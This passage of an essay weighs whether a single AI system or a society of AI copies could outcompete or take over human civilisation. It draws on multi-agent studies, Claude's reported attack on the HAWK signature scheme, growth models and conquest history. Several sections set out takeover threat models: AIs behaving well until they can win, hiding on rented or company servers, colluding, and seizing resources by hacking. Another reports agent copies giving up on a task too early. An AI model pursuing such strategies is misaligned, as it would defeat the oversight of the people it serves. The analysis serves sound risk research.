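Some of these advantages already exist. Developers can copy a model exactly, but the copy contains only what the model learned in training and any notes it saved while working. Merging copies is harder than making them. Averaging the weights of two copies that have learned different things works only sometimes, and agents that divide up a problem usually combine only their written results.

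Sharing a memory is difficult for AI agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that an agent working alone can consult everything it has done so far, while the members of a team must compress what they know into messages, which lose detail. They cite a finding that after ten interactions, the agents in a team shared only about 34 per cent of their understanding of the situation. Agents read and write much faster than people, but most still communicate in words, and the exchange of brain states that Patel describes remains a prediction.

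### What Henrich thinks copies might lack

Henrich found Patel's case interesting and said he had no strong opinions about it, but he had several worries. One was that exact copying removes mistakes, and many innovations began when somebody copied something wrongly and got a better result.

A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows why this could matter. Everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person, whose skill is z. A learner's most likely result is z − α, where α is what copying usually loses, but results vary, and β measures how much. On average, the best learner in the group reaches about

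z − α + β(0.58 + ln N)

The group improves only if β(0.58 + ln N) is greater than α. If α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 1,000 gains about 2.5 units of skill per generation, while a group of ten loses about 2.1. Perfect copying makes both α and β zero, so the group's skill never changes.

Software can avoid this problem because a company can keep the original model while copies of it experiment. With the same numbers, ten experimenting copies would beat the original in only about one generation in 15, but the company could go back to the original in all the others. The model would therefore improve slowly, whereas a group of ten people would get worse.

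The danger is that the company might not let the copies vary enough. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to people who use AI. In its main example, people who let AI do most of the work lose half as much in copying, but their results also vary half as much. People who only ask it for advice lose 20 per cent less, with 5 per cent less variation. Groups that relied heavily on AI did better at first, but the others overtook them after 18 generations. Within a mixed group, heavy reliance still spread, because it gave each person better results. The simulation doesn't include societies of AIs, but a company that always chose its most reliable copies could also end up with too little variation.

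Henrich also worried about losing chance meetings. He mentioned a study of phone locations in Silicon Valley that found companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Patel answered that AIs could in effect meet everyone at once. That would help, but a coffee shop is useful partly because it exposes people to ideas they weren't looking for. An AI that had read everything would still have to notice which two facts belonged together, though it could try many random pairs with little effort.

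Human societies also suffer wars, epidemics, bad weather and economic crises, which bring new information and new problems. Henrich feared that an AI society might be too uniform and sheltered. This seems a serious problem for AIs that work only with each other, but AIs that ran factories or sold things to people would meet many of the same shocks as everyone else.

Henrich's last worry was about institutions. He thinks the medieval Church, by breaking up extended families, changed European societies in ways that eventually helped cause the Industrial Revolution, and he wasn't sure an AI would have thought of that. Patel replied that AIs could try out many more kinds of organization and copy the successful ones exactly. Henrich liked the broad idea, but he pointed out that a company kept exactly as it was at its best might fail a decade later, when conditions had changed. He suggested keeping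 "lots of different variants". Testing them could still be slow, since the effects of the Church's policy took centuries to appear.

### Kasparov against 50,000 people

Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI reply that "Humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently", so he thinks a single AI wouldn't need anything like humanity's total brainpower to compete with it. His evidence is a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Thousands of them voted on each move, and four chess masters led their discussions. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky suggests that speech is too slow to join brains together well.

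In later games, crowds have both drawn with and lost to top players. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that a crowd drew with Carlsen in 2025 and that he praised its "very, very sound chess". Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. A crowd also drew with Carlsen in 2002, but he was only 11.

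How a crowd organizes itself probably matters too. According to The Week in Chess's *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025), the team that drew with Carlsen also had expert advisers. The game started from a randomized position, so neither side could rely much on memorized openings.

Even Kasparov's 1999 game against a team of voters is weaker evidence against crowds than it looks. He said he had never put so much effort into any other game, and he would have beaten the average voter easily. Together, the voters therefore played far better than most of them would have alone, though nowhere near thousands of times better. Voting also picks the most popular move each turn, which may belong to a different plan from the previous move.

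Chess is also a poor model of what civilizations do. The voters all had to agree on one move, whereas people building a railway can divide the work. And Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so the game was partly a contest between two products of the same culture. Still, the game shows that one excellent mind can beat thousands of weaker ones when the work is hard to divide.

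### When more agents help

Teams of AI agents show a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing power.

Teams did best in financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of a problem and report to a coordinator. This improved performance by 80.8 per cent over a single agent. In a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

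These tests may understate what a rich company could do with copies. Total computing power was fixed, so adding agents left less for each one. A company that doubled its computing power could double its agents without reducing each agent's share. But extra computing power wouldn't help much with a task that the agents couldn't divide.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a society of copies in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran teams of one to eight agents, all using the same model but with different personalities and areas of expertise. The agents took turns adding to a discussion, and one of them then wrote the final answer. As teams grew, the performance of those using more capable models usually rose to a peak and then fell. Small models gained nothing from working in teams.

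In one test on abstract algebra, teams of two got about 61 per cent of answers right, teams of four about 73 per cent and teams of eight about 65 per cent. The researchers kept the length of the discussion constant, so the larger teams weren't simply struggling with more text. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the teams answered three times, so teams of four beat teams of eight by only four answers out of 51 (37 to 33). The models were also old by 2026 standards. In another experiment that Li and colleagues mention, hundreds or thousands of agents passed messages only to their neighbours, and the gains levelled off instead of reversing.

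One agent can sometimes replace a team of agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns the members' specialities into a library of skills for a single agent, which then does nearly as well as the team with much less computation. This works until the agent has so many similar skills that it can't tell which to use. Sorting the skills into groups helps, just as departments help a large organization.

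### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how a small team of copies of its model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK, a method for proving who sent a digital message. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate to become a US standard. Human experts had missed the weakness in two rounds of review over two years. Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing.

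HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points, with more than 1,000 dimensions in the versions proposed for use. The public key describes a very simple lattice in disguise, and the secret key removes the disguise. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that anyone who knew one unusual symmetry of the disguised lattice could find the secret key much faster. A symmetry is a way of moving the lattice so that every point lands on a lattice point. They didn't know of such a symmetry, and took their result as evidence that finding one would be hard.

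Claude found one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain the attack in three steps:

1. From the public key, the attacker builds another lattice, half the size of the original, whose shortest vectors reveal unusual symmetries. Earlier attacks had all used the same basic symmetry of HAWK's number system, and Claude tried a different one.
2. The attacker finds those shortest vectors with a method that the cryptographer Léo Ducas had published, after adapting part of the proof.
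3. The attacker uses van Gent and Pulles's method to turn a symmetry into the secret key.

For one proposed version of HAWK, this reduced the estimated work of an attack from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸, making it about four trillion times easier. A less cautious estimate is 2⁸¹, with an exponent close to half the original. Even 2⁸¹ steps would be impractical, but the attack recovered keys from a deliberately weak version within a few hours on one server. Doubling the size of the keys could have restored HAWK's strength but would have removed its main advantage, so its designers withdrew HAWK.

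Claude's attack depended on published human work. Two of its three steps used methods from Ducas and Pulles, who were among HAWK's designers. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. A person reached similar results later the same week, although anyone who had heard about Claude's attack would have known there was something to find. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, says that Claude invented no fundamentally new mathematics but applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had.

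Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but this comparison overstates Claude's advantage. The reviewers had other candidates to examine and other jobs, and some of them spent the time inventing the tools that Claude used. A fairer comparison starts in June 2025, when van Gent and Pulles's paper appeared. From then on, experts knew what to look for, and about a year passed before Anthropic told HAWK's designers that Claude had found it. The cost was roughly what a university pays to employ a junior researcher for a year.

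Claude also had a human partner, who knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices. He mostly helped with organization, such as advising the agents on how to keep track of their ideas. Straznickas and Weis write that AI assisted most of the mathematical discoveries, while people mainly directed, organized and checked the work. The copies therefore did most of the thinking for the last step, but they built on work that had taken human experts years.

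AI may be able to do more than take last steps. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had announced that another model, Claude Fable 5, had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939. But Ducas points out that mathematics also needs people to classify, compare and unify what others have found, and he doesn't think AI does this yet. Without that work, a civilization might soon lose track of what it knew.

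Claude's team used about $1,700 worth of computing an hour. At the same prices, a million such teams would cost about $1.7 billion an hour, or nearly $15 trillion a year, roughly half of US economic output. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast, and Anthropic doesn't pay what its customers do, so this limit isn't permanent. For now, though, nobody can run enough copies to match the number of human researchers.

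### Whether copies make the same mistakes

Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of finding an important idea. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 copies finds it is 88 per cent. If they all think alike, the chance is still 10 per cent.

In Claude's cryptography work, two copies had the key idea for the HAWK attack. One wrongly rejected it as unworkable, while the other found a way to use it. They exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack worked. So even copies of the same model can correct each other, because they follow different lines of thought.

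In a second project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. At first the copies of Claude all made the same mistake of hardly trying, and wrote that they had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher then sent a message saying that the models tended to give up because they thought the task was impossible. Claude rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas, and over the next three days the researcher sent three more short messages insisting on original research. Claude found an attack between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best, though still completely impractical.

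The researcher contributed no cryptography to the discovery but refused to accept what every copy believed. A developer could write the same encouragement into the instructions beforehand. But shared mistakes that nobody has noticed yet are harder to prepare for, and an outsider is more likely than another copy to notice them.

The AES project also contained a small cumulative culture. One copy read what earlier copies had discovered, and others' criticisms of it, before having the crucial idea. It then wrote a report that later copies used to develop the rest of the attack. This took about a week and involved only one problem. The project shows that copies can build on each other's work, but not how long they could continue without people to choose the problems and check the answers.

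Checking was the slowest part. Two researchers who weren't experts in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone could run the program and see whether it recovered a key. If a society of copies produces ideas faster than anyone can test them, it may pass on errors as efficiently as it passes on discoveries.

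Whether copies can check each other depends on how they work together. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members worked separately and then pooled their answers multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked the members' work. Li and colleagues cite research in which agents worked out the right answer and then abandoned it to agree with the group.

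Even a single model may contain some variety. Evans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before answering, often produce something like a debate between people with different points of view. Nobody trained them to do this. It became more common when developers rewarded models only for correct answers, and encouraging it made the answers more accurate. But all the imagined speakers draw on the same training text. Their debate can produce different conclusions from that text, but it can't reveal how a particular machine sounds just before it breaks unless someone wrote that down.

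### A city or an army

Evans and colleagues expect AI to grow like a city rather than a single enormous mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from connecting minds, not from improving individual brains. They think the next leap will involve eight billion people and perhaps trillions of AI agents, with institutions in which some AIs check the power of others.

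They mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of this future. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls it "a uniquely messy corpus" and warns that on a similar site for research papers, some of the supposed agents may have been people. Such sites are therefore weak evidence of how AI societies would behave. The agent teams that solve problems are better evidence, and they suggest that capable AIs can achieve more by dividing work and criticizing each other.

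A defender who relies on a society of copies concedes a lot to the cultural-evolution objection. If even a superhuman AI needs thousands of colleagues, earlier reports to build on and a way to catch mistakes, then the critics are right about how minds achieve great things. Levy's Martian model, in which one brilliant thinker reasons through every problem alone, would be wrong about AIs as well as people.

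But the critics also say that no single system could outcompete what many people have built up together, and a society of copies of one system is a serious answer to that. An army is a society whose members specialize, learn from each other and argue about tactics, yet fight on the same side. Evans and colleagues give good reasons to expect powerful AI to be social, but those reasons apply as well to an army as to a city, whose residents have different goals. They call conflict a resource, but the members of an agent's temporary internal society would disagree about the answer and still agree on what to do with it.

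It is still unclear whether a system could keep enough variety while holding on to a common aim. Henrich told Patel that human groups have always found it hard to stay united. As they spread out, their languages diverge, they marry within the group, and they come to see their neighbours as outsiders. AIs don't have to spread out, but variants with different training and experience might also develop different goals. They would then be rivals rather than a single AI system. A company could prevent this by keeping its copies nearly identical, but the copies would then be more likely to miss the same things.

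## Whether greater knowledge would become greater power

An AI system that knew far more than people would still have to turn its knowledge into control. It could produce so much that everyone else became economically unimportant, much as a company can come to dominate one industry after another by outproducing its rivals. Or it could seize what other people had already built, as a general can seize a country in a coup without knowing how to build a tank.

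The cultural-evolution objection is mainly about whether a single AI could outproduce the rest of society. Levy argues that no lone mind could invent everything the Inuit use, and Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow the economy around it. Neither argument addresses how hard it would be to take Inuit boats or the economy's factories from their owners. The difference between producing things and seizing them came up briefly in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. Yudkowsky pointed out that many competitors can use the same good design, but an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet can then defend them against other AIs. Hanson's own list of conditions that help a leader pull ahead includes resources that are worth much more than it takes to seize and defend them.

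### How long overtaking would take

Suppose a project starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's capability, roughly the ability to produce goods and knowledge. Everyone else together has 999 times as much. If the project's continuous growth rate is higher than everyone else's by g a year, it matches their combined capability after ln(999)/g years, or about 6.9/g. If leaks let the others pick up 90 per cent of that lead in growth, g falls to a tenth of its original value and catching up takes ten times as long.

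| Lead in growth rate, g | Growth relative to everyone else in a year | Time to equal everyone else | Time if 90% of the lead leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 69 years | 690 years |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 8 months | 6.9 years |

These figures are an illustration, and nobody knows what g would be, but they show that the project's starting size matters less than we might expect. A project that began ten times larger, with 1 per cent of the world's capability, would take only a third less time. The critics' case therefore depends less on how much humanity has accumulated than on whether a project could keep growing much faster than everyone else.

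*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, gives one way to guess at g. It starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a continuous rate of about 1.4 a year. If automated researchers made the leader's software improve four times as fast, its lead in the annual rate would be 4.2. Sytsma assumes that only half of software progress improves the technology as a whole, and that only a quarter of the advantage survives imitation and leaks. That leaves a lead of just over 0.5, at which our small project would need about 13 years. Sytsma treats that lead as the top of a wide range, and nobody has measured the share that survives imitation and leaks.

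Sytsma also simulated competition between two economies, one of which had a head start of up to two years. In about half of the 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the lead faded. We shouldn't read these shares as probabilities. Nearly all the extreme results came from runs in which a lead in technology was self-reinforcing, and the range of values he chose made that true in about five runs out of eight. He also assumed that AI can replace human workers perfectly and works reliably.

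Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that keeps accelerating because output pays for more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. If each economy grows faster the larger it is, the largest pulls away from the others, and a small project would fall further behind. Trade also makes it harder for one country to pull away, because the others can combine into a larger trading bloc. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output and work hard to stop others from copying its technology.

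One company might still manage it, though Forethought thinks this unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Then it would have to acquire more machines, buildings and other physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion worth that everyone else owns. If it started with $1 trillion worth and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year at first. At that rate, the company would need between eight and nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. A later note on the essay says that faster doubling now seems more plausible if the AI has already gone through a burst of self-improvement.

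Hanson expects leaks to shrink such leads, and Forethought gives another reason they might shrink. An American AI company would have plenty of thinking to sell but few factories, so it could earn the most by telling workers in, say, German factories how to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where other people could take them apart. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader replies that people leak and spy at an ordinary human pace. At the fastest rate in the table, a project would grow about 150-fold relative to everyone else in the six months it might take a secret to get out.

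### What slows the step from ideas to power

Most of the delays come after someone has a good idea. In *AI in Science*, published in September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues from Google and several universities presented unusually detailed evidence on this. They surveyed 637 American and British scientists and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and more than 2,600 specialized AI models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

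About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Some 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 per cent said theirs had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, among scientists who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

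The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, and people's estimates of their own time savings are often unreliable. A backlog can also grow without discovery stalling. A laboratory that used to have ten ideas a year and test all of them might now have 40 and test 15. Its backlog would grow by 25 a year even though it was testing more ideas. The survey is good evidence that generating ideas has sped up more than testing them has, but it doesn't measure discoveries.

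It also describes people using AI, whereas an AI that ran its own laboratory might waste less time. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says he expects AI to help choose which hypotheses to test. But about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to pursue safer projects. If Derex is right that human culture stays open-ended because people keep finding new effects to exploit, safer projects could slow progress in the long run.

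The size of the delay varies greatly between fields. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up only 5 per cent of a project, so doing them faster would save little time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest breakthroughs have tended to come in fields that already had strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology. This fits the critics' view, since those data are part of humanity's accumulated capital. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98 per cent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though all of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

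Building a factory takes longer than developing a theory. According to Sytsma's sources, a computer-chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. An AI might design a better factory in a day, but it would still need land, a power supply and machines that only a few companies make.

Outproducing everyone also requires other people's cooperation. Customers have to trust an AI with their money or their health, and suppliers can refuse to deal with it. Forethought points out that a company trying to outgrow the world would face antitrust cases and its government would have strong security reasons to step in. But law doesn't always favour people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and keep them safe, while few comparable rules apply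 to AI systems.

These delays matter less if an AI seizes resources than if it tries to outproduce others. AI advances fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer immediately. Breaking into other computers is such a task, since an attack program either gets in or doesn't. An AI could therefore become very good at seizing resources well before it became good at producing them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

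Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks the history of conquest shows that an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined, contrary to what some people believe. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had and brought down the Aztec empire within a few years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and had largely succeeded by 1513.

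Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons were enough to conquer Mexico. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doesn't think they would have succeeded. He attributes much of the invaders' success to their skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. Pizarro's plan resembled what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for a century. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same kind of advantage. He also imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and end up ruled by the advisers.

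The usual objection is that the Spaniards did not win alone. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were local people who wanted to end Aztec rule, and smallpox had killed much of the city's population. Kokotajlo answers that disease didn't help Afonso. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he expected to find that disease had mattered in Peru mainly because it reduced the number of troops and set off a civil war. He says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading history books hasn't changed his overall opinion.

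The point about allies partly supports his case. Cortés didn't need an army as large as the Aztecs' because he could persuade their enemies to fight. In the following century, Spain ruled many of those allies too. An AI that won over discontented people by offering them something they wanted might not need many robots. But this works only where people are already divided, and potential allies today would know what happened to Cortés's allies.

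Levy could point out that the invaders relied on culture, so the conquests aren't examples of intelligence defeating it. Their ships, steel, horses and writing came from very large and old cultures. Their experience was cultural too, since each expedition learned from earlier ones. An AI would start with the written part of this inheritance, but so would its opponents. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was far behind in technology, but it adopted Western weapons and industry within a few decades and kept its independence.

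Conquest also fails more often than the famous cases suggest. Kokotajlo argues that he hasn't simply picked the successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But about 300 men marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden. The conquests show that a small force can take over a much larger society, but they are weak evidence of how likely an AI would be to succeed.

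Cortés's conquest exposes a gap in the cultural-evolution objection. Cortés couldn't have built the Aztec capital or fed its people. He took over a society that already worked, and its people went on farming and paying tribute. An AI could similarly gain the use of accumulated capital that it could never have created, provided it could replace the people who operate that capital or get them to continue.

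### Many AIs acting together

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs could take over even if they were no more capable than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he estimates that a company could use the computing power that trained the first human-level AI to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These AIs could earn money to run more copies, or find ways to run more on the same hardware.

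Karnofsky expects people to use such AIs throughout the economy, perhaps including in factories and weapons. If the AIs wanted to take over, they could behave well until they had a real chance of winning, just as revolutionaries avoid isolated attacks that would fail. They would need somewhere to run where people couldn't switch them off. Human allies could rent servers for them, or they could hide their work on a company's own machines.

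His numbers depend on an old forecast that training an AI would cost vastly more than running it. At today's prices, nobody could run that many copies, but the argument only requires a very large number of capable AIs.

The cultural-evolution objection is much weaker against a large group of AIs that have learned from the same cultural inheritance as people, whether they are copies of one system or come from several companies. Critics would need another reason to expect people to win, such as human control of the electricity supply.

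Many people reply that rival AIs would check one another. Banks, armies and newspapers would have their own AIs looking for intruders, and if an AI tried to recruit others for a takeover, one of them might report it. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but he doesn't think it would help if the AIs all had different goals from people and were willing to work together. He assumes they would be willing, though AIs with different owners and training might not trust each other.

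How well this check works depends on how many different models people use. Suppose each model has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a plot, and all copies of a model make the same choice. With 15 unrelated models, the chance that at least one reports it is over 96 per cent. With three, it is about 49 per cent, however many copies exist. If the models had learned from one another's output, their choices would be less independent, and the chance of a report would be lower still. Somebody would also have to believe the report and act on it in time.

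A balance among powerful rivals doesn't necessarily protect anyone weaker. In the 1880s the European powers watched each other closely, and none could have taken all of Africa. They met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming its territory and invited no African rulers. If AIs had interests of their own, they might similarly lose less by dividing up what they wanted than by fighting over it. People would be safer if the AIs checking each other also answered to human institutions, and if those institutions could tell when an AI stopped answering to them.

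### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, and about 70 per cent of output is consumer spending. Companies therefore have to hire people and sell them what they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them.

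If AIs did these jobs better and more cheaply, those reasons would weaken. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose business to one that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need to please its citizens. These changes would reinforce each other, because rich companies could influence laws and public opinion. People might still live comfortably for a long time while more and more of the economy served other purposes. In the worst case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy.

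The cultural part of the argument draws on Boyd and Richerson, whose work also supports the cultural-evolution objection. Ideas have always needed human followers, so an idea that badly harmed its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. AIs could keep such ideas alive without people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example: Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

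If the critics are right that people owe their power to culture, that is a strong reason to care about who carries culture on. An AI system would not have to outcompete the culture people have built up if people gradually handed it over to the system.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a process involving many agents, with no single agent causing it and no single event defining it. Such a loss would not be a takeover by a single AI, so it doesn't support the argument from chimpanzees. But the cultural-evolution objection doesn't show that we are safe from it either.

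It is uncertain whether people would lose their influence just because nobody needed their work. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence, though they live among workers who expect to retire too. Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and many of them are autocracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are already strong. But even an oil state needs people to run its offices and serve in its army.

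*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People losing their jobs might vote to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would be hard, because a country or company that held back could fall behind others that didn't.

Rivalry makes it harder for one AI system to take over, but it also pushes companies and governments to let AI make more of their decisions. An agreement to keep people in charge could relieve that pressure, but it would have to bind competitors in other countries too.
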